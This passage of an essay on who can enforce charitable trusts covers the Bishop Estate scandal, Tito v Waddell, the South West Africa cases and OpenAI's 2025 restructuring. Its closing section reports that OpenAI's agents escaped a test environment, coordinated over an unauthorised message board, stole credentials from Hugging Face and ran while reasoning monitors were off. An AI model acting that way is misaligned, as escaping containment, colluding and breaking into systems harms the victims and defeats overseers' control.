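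In 1990 a deputy attorney general warned in a letter that the trustees might be misusing the estate's property if they lobbied against cuts to their pay. The estate later spent about $1 million fighting a federal law that would let the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) make people repay excessive compensation from charities.

A court-appointed reviewer, known as a master, examined the trustees' performance. One master, Jim Duffy, recommended in both 1992 and 1993 that the trustees produce a long-term plan, and the next master repeated the advice in 1995, but they still had no such plan in 1997. Duffy thought that the trustees could "simply outlast any master". King and colleagues wrote that no attorney general had ever sued to punish or remove a trustee.

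Brandt, King and colleagues (1999) recall in *Renewed Trust* that in 1997 a group of Hawaiians asked for a meeting to complain about some of the trustees. That August the Honolulu Star-Bulletin published *Broken Trust*, written by a group that included a federal judge, a retired state judge, a priest who chaired another royal trust and a former principal of the girls' school.

Three days later the governor, Ben Cayetano, opened an investigation. Within about a month, the attorney general, Margery Bronster, found reasons to continue it (Pang, 1997, *'Broken Trust' authors praise Bronster's report*). Before the end of the year, four of the five justices had agreed to stop choosing trustees. In 1998 the legislature replaced the pay formula with a requirement that trustees' pay be reasonable.

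Bronster asked a court to remove all five trustees, but the case moved slowly. In October 1998 the judge took time to consider her request for their temporary removal, and he had not ruled by December. The main trial was unlikely to begin before 2000.

The IRS had more leverage. It had begun auditing the estate about two years before *Broken Trust*, and it now threatened to revoke the estate's tax exemption. Losing the exemption would have punished the schools for what the trustees had done, so the judge had a strong reason to act quickly. He temporarily removed four trustees in May 1999, and Stender stepped down. By the end of the year, all five had left permanently. The Honolulu Star-Bulletin's *Legacy Betrayed* (2006) credits both public anger and the IRS.

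Bronster, the first attorney general to try to remove the trustees, lost her job before they left office. Hawaii is one of the few states where the governor appoints the attorney general with the Senate's consent. Cayetano nominated her for a second term, but in April 1999 the Senate refused to confirm her.

Her investigation did have a lasting effect on the office. The Hawaii Department of the Attorney General's *20 Years Ago, Bishop Estate Scandal Led to Strict Charities Oversight* (2017) traces the office's permanent charities group to the scandal.

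### Five ways public enforcement fails

**Lack of staff.** Both charities were rich and famous, so they attracted far more attention than most. The best evidence on ordinary supervision is a 2016 study by Columbia Law School and the Urban Institute, a research organisation. They reviewed the law in 56 states, territories and other jurisdictions and surveyed the offices that supervise charities. At least one office replied in 47 of those jurisdictions.

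The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Many States Don't Have a Full-Time Charity Regulator, Report Says* (2016) reports that nearly a third of the jurisdictions surveyed had less than one full-time post for supervising charities. More than half had fewer than three, counting investigators, accountants and support staff as well as lawyers, according to *More Resources Needed for State Charities Oversight* (2016). Only 13 had a separate charities bureau in the attorney general's office. These offices spent much of their effort on dishonest fundraising, the most common subject of enforcement. In a later analysis of the same survey, the Urban Institute linked an office's staffing to the range of work it did.

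More money would help, but it would not have solved the problem in Pennsylvania, where Fisher had enough lawyers to stop a multibillion-dollar sale.

An attorney general may lack the information needed to enforce a charitable trust, because he usually learns about a charity from its own reports or from someone who complains. The will that created the Bishop Estate required the trustees to publish a list of their investments in a newspaper every year, but they didn't. As late as 1998 they valued the whole estate at about $2 billion, although officials had assessed its land on one island at nearly $5 billion. Even the court-appointed master compared getting information from the trustees to getting it from the CIA.

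People close to a charity often know more about it than the state does. Former pupils alerted Pennsylvania's attorney general, and *Broken Trust* drew on interviews with former justices and estate insiders. But people have less reason to collect evidence if they can't use it in court themselves.

An enforcer is **captured** when he depends on the people he is meant to supervise, or on their friends. According to King and colleagues, one of Hawaii's attorneys general had helped run the campaign of John Waihee, governor from 1986 to 1994. Waihee appointed all five justices who were choosing the trustees in 1997. After he left office, he joined a law firm that received millions of dollars from the estate.

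An attorney general who sued the trustees would have been opposing some of the most powerful people in his political circle, though this does not prove that any attorney general ignored a breach of trust as a favour. The IRS was in a better position to act because its officials did not owe their jobs to Hawaiian politicians.

**Parochialism** is an attorney general's use of a charity to help local people whom it was not set up to serve. Klick and Sitkoff borrow the idea from the legal scholar Evelyn Brody, who also repeats a joke that attorneys general aspire to be governor. Hershey is the clearest example. Fisher's office had encouraged the directors to diversify, and his lawyers conceded during the appeal that diversifying would be desirable, but he opposed the sale once voters objected to it.

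Fisher may have been sincere in his views about the town, but that would not have helped the pupils, who needed someone to argue for the school alone. He was the only public officer who could have done that, and he was arguing for the town.

**Discretion that no court reviews.** A judge can reject a case that an attorney general brings, as Pellegrini would have done, but an attorney general's failure to act is much harder to challenge. Nobody in Hawaii could make the attorney general act on the warnings of 1989 and 1990, and the Hershey alumni could not ask a court whether the changes of 2003 were good for the school. This makes the other failures worse, because a captured or overworked attorney general can ignore a complaint.

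### The case for a single enforcer

There are still good reasons to give one public officer the main responsibility for suing. Charities help large numbers of people, many of whom disagree with how the money is spent. If every former pupil could sue, a school might spend its time in court, and would pay its lawyers with money meant for children. By late 1998 the investigations and lawsuits involving the Bishop Estate had cost an estimated $5 million, and the estate was reportedly paying one law firm nearly $100,000 a month.

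Private claimants may also have aims of their own. The Hershey alumni were loyal to the school, but they had objected to attempts to modernise it, and the school they remember fondly may not suit present pupils. Colins, who had upheld Fisher's injunction in 2002, later dissented when his court allowed the alumni to sue. He called this "a dangerous expansion of standing" and said it would interfere with the attorney general's duties (reproduced on FindLaw).

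This is a good argument against letting everyone sue, but a weaker one for letting only the attorney general sue. A court could require claimants to have a close connection with the charity and to show serious evidence before a case proceeds. Almost half of American states already let a charity's donor sue, according to Klick and Sitkoff. King and colleagues suggested an independent public watchdog to regularly monitor Hawaii's charitable trusts.

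Defenders of the present system also point out that an attorney general, unlike a private claimant, answers to the voters. In Hawaii public pressure did eventually force the state to act. But an election is a poor way to judge how an attorney general treats one charity. Pennsylvanians who thought that Fisher had sacrificed the school to the town could not protest by voting for Rendell, who had also opposed the sale.

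The people a charity serves may have no vote in the state whose attorney general supervises it. The Hershey pupils were children, and some came from other states. If a charity exists to benefit everyone in the world, almost none of its beneficiaries will be able to vote in that state.

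## Tito v Waddell and South West Africa: governments called trustees

The trustees of a charitable trust owe a duty that a court could enforce, even if the attorney general neglects the trust. A government that says it holds land or money "in trust" for a people may owe no such duty. An English judge reached this conclusion in Tito v Waddell (1976), which concerned a Pacific island that Britain helped to mine for fertiliser. In South West Africa (1966), the International Court of Justice heard a claim in full about an African territory that South Africa ruled under apartheid, then rejected it on the ground that the two countries suing had no legal right of their own in the matter.

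### The phosphate of Ocean Island

Ocean Island lies just south of the Equator, about 160 miles from Nauru. Its people, the Banabans, call it Banaba. About 500 of them lived there in 1900, when phosphate was discovered and a British mining company moved in. In 1920 Britain, Australia and New Zealand took over the business and ran it through three officials, the British Phosphate Commissioners.

Japanese forces occupied Ocean Island in 1942 and moved most of the Banabans away. The war left the island uninhabitable, so the Banabans settled on Rabi, an island in Fiji bought for them with phosphate royalties. Mining resumed without them, and by 1976 it had stripped about three-quarters of Ocean Island. Little would soon remain except bare coral pinnacles.

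The Banabans' main complaint was that their royalties had been too low. According to *Tito and Others v. Waddell and Others (No. 2)* (1977) in the Law Reports, a colonial law of 1928 allowed the Crown to take land for mining and an official to lease it to the commissioners, and required the royalties to be held "in trust" for the islanders. In 1931 the resident commissioner, a colonial official, fixed the royalty on 150 acres taken under this law.

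The Banabans argued that the Crown had been on both sides of the royalty deal, because the commissioners who paid the royalty were also under its control. A low royalty helped to keep phosphate cheap for farmers in Australia and New Zealand. If a trustee rents a child's house to herself at half the market rent, a court can make her pay the difference. The Banabans wanted the same from the Crown. They also challenged a 1947 agreement that opened another 671 acres to mining. They said the Crown should have told the landowners that the phosphate was selling below its true value, and made sure they got either a full price or independent advice.

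Rotan Tito, a landowner, and the Banabans' council of leaders sued the attorney general as the Crown's representative. In a charity case, they might have asked him for help instead. Sir Robert Megarry, who later said that a discretionary trust for everyone in the world would be unworkable, heard this claim together with one against the commissioners. The hearing took 206 days, and he also visited the island.

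He rejected the whole claim against the Crown. According to The Times' *Banabans fail* (1976), a law report published the same week, he held that the words "in trust" in the colonial law described a duty of government, which courts do not enforce as a trust. That duty also belonged to the government of the colony, the Gilbert and Ellice Islands, and not to the government in London, even though the colonial government acted in the Crown's name. The 1947 agreement supported the Banabans' claim even less.

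The landowners did better with an ordinary contract. In 1913 the mining company had agreed to replant worked-out land, where possible, with coconuts and other food-bearing trees. Megarry held that the commissioners had taken over this promise and that the present owners of the plots could enforce it. He awarded damages, to be worked out later, instead of ordering the commissioners to plant trees. The islanders therefore had a remedy for the missing trees, because the company had promised them to the landowners, but no remedy for decades of royalties that were theirs "in trust" under the wording of a statute.

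### Soldiers who sued for their treasure

Megarry took his distinction from *Kinloch v Secretary of State for India* (1882). In 1858, during the Indian rebellion, British forces captured a large treasure at Kirwee in central India. Queen Victoria granted the booty by royal warrant to the Secretary of State for India, in trust to distribute it among the captors. They received some of it but believed they were owed more, and Kinloch sued on their behalf.

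The minister replied that he was a trustee for the Queen, not for the soldiers. It was for him to decide what counted as booty, and a later statement to Parliament, recorded in Hansard, said he shared it out "as a matter of grace and favour". The first judge let the claim go ahead, but the Court of Appeal reversed him, and the House of Lords upheld that decision in May 1882.

Lord Selborne, the Lord Chancellor, said that the word "trust" had two proper uses. A trust "in the lower sense" is the familiar kind, which the Court of Chancery enforces. A trust "in the higher sense" is a duty that a public servant carries out for the Crown as part of governing, and it gives no one a right to sue.

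The captors therefore had no right to an account, which is the first thing the child would have asked her aunt for. In 1884 an MP, Stewart Macliver, asked whether the Government of India had refused to account for the prize fund, which had reached it in 1858 and stayed undistributed for ten years. According to Hansard, ministers declined to reopen the matter. The captors could now pursue their claim only through Parliament, and most of the Banabans could not have voted for an MP.

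### How a court tells the two apart

Megarry said that a court must interpret the whole document, considering its nature and effect as well as its wording, to decide whether its makers meant to create a trust or to describe a duty of government. The phrase "in trust for" does not settle the matter, even in a royal warrant. A statute that requires an official to do something does not usually make that official a trustee either.

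In 1957 the Musqueam, an Indigenous community in Vancouver, Canada, surrendered about 162 acres of their reserve to the Crown "in trust" so that it could lease the land to a golf club. Officials then signed a lease on terms very different from those discussed at the meeting where the Musqueam had voted for the surrender, and did not give the community a copy until 1970. The trial judge found a breach of trust and awarded $10 million.

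The Federal Court of Appeal overturned the award in *The Queen v. Delbert Guerin* (1982). It relied on *Kinloch* and *Tito*, and on a section of the Indian Act that let the government decide whether a use of reserve land was for the band's benefit. The court reasoned that Parliament could not have meant judges to make a decision it had given to the government.

This is far more lenient to a government than to a private trustee. Bertram Baden's trustees had absolute discretion over which employees to help, and the House of Lords still held that they were trustees. One reason for some difference is that a private trustee has only the trust to consider, while a government has to weigh one people's interests against everyone else's. But those competing interests are also why the Banabans needed a court, since the government they accused of underpaying them was answerable to farmers who benefited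 from the low price.

In 1984 the Supreme Court of Canada restored the $10 million. In a passage reprinted in *lawbook co casebook equity and trusts* (2012), Dickson J expressed "some doubt" about the language of higher and lower trusts. He agreed that the Crown could be liable only for breaching an equitable obligation, but held that such an obligation could arise without a trust. The Musqueam's interest in their land was older than any statute, so the Crown owed them a duty of loyalty that a court could enforce when it took charge of leasing the land. He distinguished *Kinloch* and *Tito* because the claimants in those cases depended entirely on a government document for their share of a fund.

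That leaves *Tito* standing for people who had no right to the property until a government announced that it would hold it for them.

### A "sacred trust of civilisation"

After the First World War, the victorious powers took Germany's colonies but agreed not to annex them. The Covenant of the League of Nations, the founding treaty of the United Nations' predecessor, declared that the well-being and development of the colonies' peoples formed "a sacred trust of civilization". Countries called mandatories would govern the territories on the League's behalf. South Africa governed South West Africa, now Namibia, under a mandate of 1920.

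The mandate required South Africa to "promote to the utmost" the well-being of the inhabitants and to report every year to the League's Council. Under Article 7, "any dispute whatever" between South Africa and another League member about the mandate's provisions would go to the Permanent Court of International Justice if negotiation failed. The International Court of Justice later replaced that court.

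The League dissolved in 1946. South Africa denied that it had to report to the United Nations instead, and it extended apartheid to the territory. In 1960 Ethiopia and Liberia, both former League members, sued South Africa for breaking the mandate. The inhabitants could not sue, because only states can bring cases to the International Court.

In 1962 the Court decided by eight votes to seven that it had jurisdiction, and the case went on to a full hearing. South Africa called fourteen witnesses, and the judges sat for much of 1965. In July 1966 the Court dismissed the case without deciding whether apartheid broke the mandate or whether the mandate was still in force.

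The judges had divided seven to seven, and the president, Sir Percy Spender of Australia, used his casting vote to end the case. According to Bishop's digest, Spender and five of the six judges who sided with him in 1966 had also dissented in 1962, when they failed to stop the case at its first stage.

### Why Ethiopia and Liberia could not sue

The International Court of Justice's *South West Africa (Liberia v. South Africa)* (1966) begins by distinguishing two kinds of promise in the mandate. The first kind gave League members rights of their own. The mandate for South West Africa included only one such right, which allowed members' missionaries to enter the territory, travel and live there. The other promises governed how South Africa treated the inhabitants, and the majority held that South Africa owed those duties to the League alone. In the majority's view, mandatories were trustees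 for the League and not for "each and every member of it individually".

A League member that objected to South Africa's conduct could raise it in the Assembly, or in the Council if it had a seat there, but could not demand explanations on its own. Otherwise, the majority said, a mandatory would have faced "some 40 or 50 independent centres of invigilatory rights", meaning governments each entitled to supervise it according to their own ideas.

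The League's Council had weak powers to enforce a mandate. It normally decided by unanimous vote, and a mandatory could vote on questions about its own mandate. The Council could ask the Permanent Court for an opinion, but the mandatory did not have to follow it. Ethiopia and Liberia argued that individual League members must therefore have had the right to sue as a last resort, since otherwise a mandatory could have freely ignored the trust. The majority replied that the League's founders had knowingly accepted this risk, and that international duties that no court can enforce had "always been the rule rather than the exception".

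Their best evidence was what the same drafters wrote in other treaties. Treaties of the same period that protected minorities in countries such as Poland expressly allowed each member of the League's Council to take a dispute about a minority's treatment to court. No mandate contained such a clause. When the United Nations replaced the mandates with trusteeship agreements, it copied the mandates' wording on disputes only into agreements that also gave member states benefits of their own. The agreements for three Pacific territories, which dealt solely with the welfare of the inhabitants, left it out.

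Ethiopia and Liberia also relied on the words "sacred trust of civilization", arguing that if the trust belonged to civilisation, every civilised country had an interest in it. The majority accepted that this interest existed, but only as a moral or political one. It held that the sacred trust had "no residual juridical content", meaning that the phrase created no legal rights or duties beyond those in the written mandate.

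By then the League had been gone for twenty years, so on this view nobody was left who could enforce the mandate in court. The majority said that if this followed from a correct reading, "the consequences of this must be accepted". They refused to let any member of a community sue to protect the public interest. Some national legal systems recognise that right, but the majority said international law did not.

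An English court also won't create a claimant where none exists, but under the beneficiary principle it then makes the trustee give up the property. The aunt has to return the newspaper money to her father's estate, whereas South Africa kept the territory.

### The dissent

Seven judges disagreed. Kotaro Tanaka of Japan gave the broadest answer, in the *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Tanaka*. He thought law had developed by taking in values it had previously left out, including humanitarian ones. International law had long accepted that a state could have a legal interest in something that brought it no money or land, as Judge Jessup had shown at length in 1962. Tanaka therefore saw no reason to limit Ethiopia and Liberia's legal interest to the treatment of their missionaries.

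The majority did not really deny this. They said that legal interests need not be material, but must be "clearly vested in those who claim them, by some text". The judges therefore disagreed about Article 7. Luis Padilla Nervo of Mexico, in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Padilla Nervo* (1966), thought that the mandate and this article gave the two countries a right to have the sacred trust performed and a legal interest in the case. The majority thought that Article 7 only gave states access to the court, and that a state still had to find a right of its own elsewhere in the mandate.

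The dissenters had the better reading of the wording. Article 7 covered "any dispute whatever" about "the provisions of the Mandate", which is an odd way to describe only disputes over matters such as missionaries. The majority said the drafters had written the clause for mandates with many commercial provisions and then put it into all of them as a matter of routine. The minorities treaties do make it less likely that the drafters meant every League member to police every mandate. But Article 7 named the claimants and the court, and half the judges still held that a claimant could not sue over the treatment of the inhabitants because the clause did not expressly say so.

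The timing added to the anger. AALCO, a body where Asian and African governments consult on international law, complained that after "so much effort, energy and expense" there was still no ruling on whether apartheid broke the mandate. Spender (1966) said in a declaration that judges should not discuss that question, even in separate opinions, because the Court had not reached it.

### The 1971 opinion

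The Court gave its answer at the request of a different party, the United Nations Security Council. Later in 1966 the General Assembly declared that South Africa had broken the mandate through apartheid and that the mandate had ended, according to Quimbee's *Advisory Opinion on Namibia*. South Africa ignored the declaration. The Security Council called on it to leave in 1969, declared its presence illegal in January 1970, and that July asked the Court what the legal consequences were for other states, according to the International Court of Justice's overview.

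The International Court of Justice's *Advisory Opinion on the Legal Consequences for States of the Continued Presence* (1971) held by thirteen votes to two that South Africa was in Namibia illegally and had to withdraw its administration at once. It treated the United Nations as the League's successor in supervising the mandate. It also held, by eleven votes to four, that other UN members had to recognise the occupation as illegal.

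The Court's membership had changed a good deal by then. *I.C.J. Advisory Opinion on the Legal Consequences for States* (1971) records two votes against the first point, by Sir Gerald Fitzmaurice and André Gros, who had both voted with Spender in 1966. Of the judges who had dissented in 1966, Padilla Nervo and Isaac Forster were now in the majority.

The opinion did not give Ethiopia and Liberia the right to sue that they had lacked in 1966. The Security Council did not need such a right, because the United Nations Charter lets it ask the Court for advice on a legal question. However, an advisory opinion does not bind anyone as a judgment would. The opinion strengthened the case for the pressure that other governments put on South Africa, but no court officer could make it leave, and it stayed until Namibia became independent in 1990, almost nineteen years later.

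### A charter to hold AI for humanity

Suppose fifty governments set up an international body to hold shares in AI companies "in trust for all humanity", much as they have agreed to hold the minerals of the deep seabed. In its charter, the body promises to use the dividends for the good of mankind. Ten years later, it is spending most of them on its richest members.

No court has considered such a charter, but it seems safe to infer from these cases that **a charter saying an international body will hold AI or its gains for humanity creates no enforceable trust unless it also says who may sue, where, and for what.** Without those terms, a judge could treat the promise as a duty of government, as Megarry did with the royalties. The exception that helped the Musqueam would probably not apply, because they already had rights in their land, whereas humanity's only claim to the shares would come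 from the charter.

The drafters would have to choose carefully who can sue. If every member state could sue over everything, the body might spend its time answering governments that disagree about what is good for mankind. If only the body's own council could sue, the members receiving the money might have enough votes to prevent it. One answer would be to give an independent official a duty to investigate complaints and go to court, and to let a small group of states sue if the official did nothing. The charter should also specify who takes over if the body that appoints this official disappears, as the League did.

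Sending disputes to the International Court would not be enough. The Court hears cases only between states, so nobody could sue the body there. The body's critics could get at most an advisory opinion, and only if an organ entitled to request one did so. National courts usually have to respect an international organisation's immunity. The charter would therefore need to create its own tribunal or include a clause waiving the body's immunity before a named court.

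It would also have to state that the claimant can sue over how the body treats humanity, and not just over a member's own share of the dividends. Ethiopia and Liberia lost because they had no such provision to rely on. The duty would also have to be definite enough for a court to judge. A court could order the body to pay half its income each year to the poorest twenty countries. But if the duty were only to serve mankind, the court would be no better placed to enforce it than Lord Eldon was with the bishop's "benevolence and liberality".

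## OpenAI and the attorneys general of California and Delaware

OpenAI's promise to benefit humanity has public enforcers, which the "sacred trust" over South West Africa lacked. Because OpenAI began as a charity, the attorneys general of California and Delaware can take it to court if it abandons its purpose. In 2025 they used this power to change its restructuring plans. A year later, after OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's computers, California sued OpenAI under consumer protection and nuisance law rather than charity law.

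### What the charity owned

OpenAI's founders dedicated the non-profit's property to ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most paid work, benefits all of humanity. Donations to the non-profit became charitable property, as did whatever it built or bought with them.

In 2019 the non-profit set up a commercial subsidiary to raise money from investors. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a former OpenAI employee and lawyers from two advocacy groups, describes the terms. The non-profit managed the subsidiary, investors could earn profits only up to a cap, and any profit above it belonged to the non-profit. OpenAI also promised that the non-profit would govern any AGI it built.

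In 2023 the press reported that the non-profit owned about 2% of the subsidiary. But its control of the business and its right to the profits above the cap could have been worth far more than that stake if OpenAI succeeded.

Apart from its financial value, control mattered because OpenAI's non-profit used it to carry out its purpose of guiding the technology. If the non-profit sold control of its subsidiary for a fair price, it would be rich but have no say over that technology. The Hershey Trust's chocolate company, by contrast, was an investment that paid for a school, and the school could have continued after a sale.

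### The plan of December 2024

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn its subsidiary into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public benefit. The PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The non-profit would hire its own staff and pay for charitable work in health care, education and science.

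The non-profit would have kept a minority stake but lost its right to the profits above the cap. Press reports valued the stake at about $30 billion, which was between 9% and 19% of the company, depending on the valuation of OpenAI. The attorneys general could still have supervised a large grant-making charity, but if the PBC had ignored its public benefit, only its stockholders could have sued.

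Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, began a review on October 9, 2024, when news of the plan came out. She hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to examine it. In California, the coalition had petitioned Attorney General Rob Bonta to have the assets moved to independent non-profits. He declined to join Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI but remained involved as the state's overseer of non-profits, according to The Star's *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2025).

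In May 2025 OpenAI said that the non-profit would keep control after all. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes this change to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. Neither had filed a lawsuit, but both had the power to, and OpenAI wanted to restructure without a legal fight.

### What OpenAI agreed to

California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office and OpenAI signed a *Memorandum of Understanding* (California Department of Justice, 2025) on October 27, 2025. Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings issued a "statement of no objection" the next day, on largely the same conditions. OpenAI's non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation, and its business became OpenAI Group PBC.

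| | Before the restructuring | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the business | The non-profit managed it | The PBC alone | The Foundation appoints the PBC's directors and can block unsafe releases |
| Priority of the mission over profit | Always | None | On safety and security only |
| The charity's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profit above the cap | About $30 billion | 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus a right to more shares if the price rises tenfold |
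| What the attorneys general can supervise | The business, through the non-profit | The charity's grants | The Foundation's use of its powers, and the terms of the deal |

The Foundation's control depends on a special class of shares, Class N, which gives it the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors and also lets it remove them. The PBC needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell its main assets or give other shares a vote on who joins the board. The Foundation's board is free to give up the Class N shares. The other stockholders can also remove PBC directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

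The memorandum lets the Foundation's directors sit on the PBC's board as well, with only two exceptions. The chair of the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee may not be a PBC director, and within a year the Foundation had to have at least one other director who was not on the PBC's board. Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on their duties from the PBC's own compliance chief and outside lawyers.

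The terms on safety are the strictest. On safety and security issues, PBC directors may consider only the mission and must ignore what a decision would cost stockholders. The Safety and Security Committee reviews how OpenAI develops and releases its models, and can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend PBC board meetings and receives the same information as the PBC's directors.

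Suppose OpenAI finishes a model that would earn $2 billion by the summer, but the committee fears the model could help people make weapons. The committee can stop the release, and the PBC's directors cannot object that the delay is too expensive. If they release the model anyway, the Foundation can replace them. But nearly all the Foundation's directors also sit on the PBC's board, so they would have to dismiss themselves. If they did nothing, Kolter or another dissenting director might go to court. Otherwise, an attorney general would have to act.

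The attorneys general therefore need to know what is happening inside the company. The Foundation must give California's attorney general, Bonta, 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the PBC, weaker Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of the state. Members of a Foundation board committee must be available to meet his office twice a year, and senior PBC staff must be available every quarter. The PBC must also publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year.

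Bonta is entitled to notice of a change of control, but he cannot veto it. If he objected, he would have to persuade OpenAI to drop the deal or ask a judge to stop it. He could hire experts to study it at the Foundation's expense.

### If OpenAI breaks the agreement

The memorandum ends only if both sides agree in writing. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and there is no penalty clause. If the Foundation failed to appoint the extra director, for example, a judge could order it to do so, but no fine would follow automatically.

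Bonta also reserved all his other rights. His promise not to object to the restructuring depended on OpenAI having given him complete and accurate information. If he later found that OpenAI had hidden something important, he could argue that the promise no longer bound him. A court would still be very reluctant to unwind the restructuring, because OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 and doing so would affect the new investors.

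The only parties to the memorandum are the attorney general and the non-profit. Many of the promises concern the PBC, which is not a party, so Bonta would probably have to ask the court to make the Foundation use its control over the company. The memorandum gives no one else a right to enforce it, so a worried employee or the coalition that petitioned Bonta can only complain to his office.

The agreement also shows whose interests each office considered. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, Jennings represents the beneficiaries of Delaware non-profits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". California's memorandum opens with recitals about jobs and tax revenue, and its first term keeps both headquarters in the state. Keeping OpenAI in San Francisco rather than Seattle doesn't harm the mission, but it doesn't benefit humanity as a whole either. Bonta bargained for Californians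 as well as for humanity, much as Pennsylvania's attorney general sided with Hershey's home town.

### Objections to the deal

Opponents of the restructuring disagreed about how bad the result was. The consumer group Public Citizen, in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, had urged both officials to reject an earlier version that would have given the non-profit a $100 billion stake. It argued that OpenAI had clearly been functioning as a for-profit business since at least November 2023, when the non-profit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within days.

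Robert Weissman of Public Citizen was no happier with the final terms. In a report by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), he called the non-profit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The Californian petitioners had wanted the non-profit completely separated from the business for the same reason. Their petition, on the San Francisco Foundation's website, described OpenAI's charitable purposes as "forsaken".

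A clean break would have produced a large charity free of OpenAI's influence but with no power over it. The petitioners thought the non-profit had already lost that power in practice. Not For Private Gain put more value on keeping that power, and called the outcome "a substantial improvement" on the original plan, although still contrary to the mission.

Its remaining objections were narrower. The Foundation has no right to govern AGI when it arrives, apart from its powers over safety and the PBC's board. The mission does not clearly come first in other decisions where profit might conflict with it, such as lobbying. The PBC's certificate of incorporation omits the Charter's promise to stop competing with, and start helping, another careful project that is close to building AGI, so the promise does not legally bind the company. OpenAI has not published the board resolution or the contract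 that define the safety committee's powers.

The Foundation has a right to more shares, but only if the PBC's share price rises at least tenfold within fifteen years. This gives the Foundation a financial reason to want fast growth, even though its committee must be willing to slow the company down.

Before the final deal, OpenAI's lawyers told Bonta in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition contained "serious misconceptions" about OpenAI's charitable focus and its commitment to its founding principles. After the restructuring, OpenAI said that the Foundation's shares and its right to more shares would make the Foundation the largest single long-term beneficiary of the company's success. *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reports that the company did not respond when CalMatters asked for details of the safeguards that would keep the Foundation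 independent.

Bonta defended the agreement in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), saying that his office had secured concessions to ensure that charitable assets were used for their intended purpose and that safety came first. Jennings said her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom" if the public needed it to. Both officials relied on their offices to enforce the deal, so the strength of their defence depended on whether the offices did so.

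### The first year

In September 2026, critics of OpenAI compared its conduct with both agreements, paragraph by paragraph (Not For Private Gain, 2026). They found that OpenAI had complied with several terms, and presumed that it had complied with many others that outsiders could not check. They rated three as potentially broken: the rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions, the duty to give the Foundation enough resources, and the requirement that most PBC directors be independent.

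The best evidence in OpenAI's favour came from Kolter, who testified in Musk's case in May 2026. He said that the safety committee had formally requested two delays to models and had caused others by asking for more information, and that nobody had resisted. This weakens Weissman's claim that the Foundation's control is illusory, although Kolter did not say which models were delayed or how serious the concerns were.

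The committee consists of part-time directors, and there was no public sign that it had its own staff. In the same trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the non-profit Foundation as a "grantmaking organization" and the PBC as the part of OpenAI that ensures safety. Under the 2025 agreements, however, the Foundation is supposed to oversee the PBC on safety.

The Foundation had started slowly as a grant-maker. It made its first full-time hires in March 2026 and planned to spend at least $1 billion over the next year. That was about half of one per cent of its stake, then worth roughly $190 billion, and a smaller proportion than the Bishop Estate spent on its schools. The comparison is a little unfair, since the Foundation was new and its wealth was in shares of a company that had not yet gone public.

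#### Eleven directors

In July 2026 the Foundation added two directors, the bank executives David Vélez and Robin Vince, and put both on the PBC's board too. That left Kolter as the only one of the ten Foundation directors who was not on the PBC's board. OpenAI had until late October to find a second Foundation director who was not on the PBC's board.

It appointed Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety, on September 9. *OpenAI Report Card*, a scorecard by critics of the company, says the appointment met the requirement but calls it "the bare minimum". The scorecard lists two of the eleven directors as serving only the Foundation, and says the timing of the appointment probably had more to do with bad publicity over safety than with good governance.

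Christiano's appointment complied with the memorandum, whatever the motive, but the term it satisfied required very little. Two directors can object and have their objection recorded in the minutes. The other nine can still outvote them on whether to remove a PBC director, and those nine would be judging themselves.

Business ties add to the problem, because Taylor, Vélez and Vince all run companies that buy OpenAI's services. The PBC's board decides which of its own members count as independent, so it can call such a director independent without breaking the agreement.

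In May 2026 a coalition called EyesOnOpenAI complained to Bonta about OpenAI's contract with Cerebras, a chip company in which Altman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, owned shares. According to ArcaMax, the coalition called this "evidence of self-dealing" and cited section 5233 of California's Corporations Code, which covers deals between a charity and its own directors. A court would first have to decide whether that section applies to a contract made by a charity's for-profit subsidiary. The coalition also wanted Bonta to look again at the memorandum before OpenAI sold shares to the public. Teri Olle, whose group belongs to the coalition, said in an Economic Security Project press release that he needed to "step in and revisit his agreement".

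### The attack on Hugging Face

On July 21, 2026, the day it announced the two new directors, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. Not For Private Gain summarises the investigations that followed. About 1,200 agents that should have had no contact exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them joined the attack, stealing credentials and copying private code. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had made the attack public.

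The weeks before the attack matter most for the attorneys general. The agents had been using an unauthorised message board since May 12. On June 27, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". On July 4, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed its cyber tests three days later, without running the monitors that read the models' reasoning.

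These were decisions about safety and security, the one area in which the mission must come before profit. But bad decisions do not prove that anyone broke the 2025 agreements. The rule to consider only the mission binds the PBC's directors, and engineers may have made these choices without telling them. To show a breach, a state would need to know what the directors and the safety committee had heard, and when. OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation of the attack, but the public record does not show what the committee did beforehand.

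The committee's wider authority over how OpenAI develops models applied here. Its best-known power did not, because it concerns releases and OpenAI had not released these models. A committee with no staff would have found it hard to use the wider authority in time, which is a better criticism of the 2025 terms than the number of directors on each board.

### Delaware's subpoena and California's lawsuit

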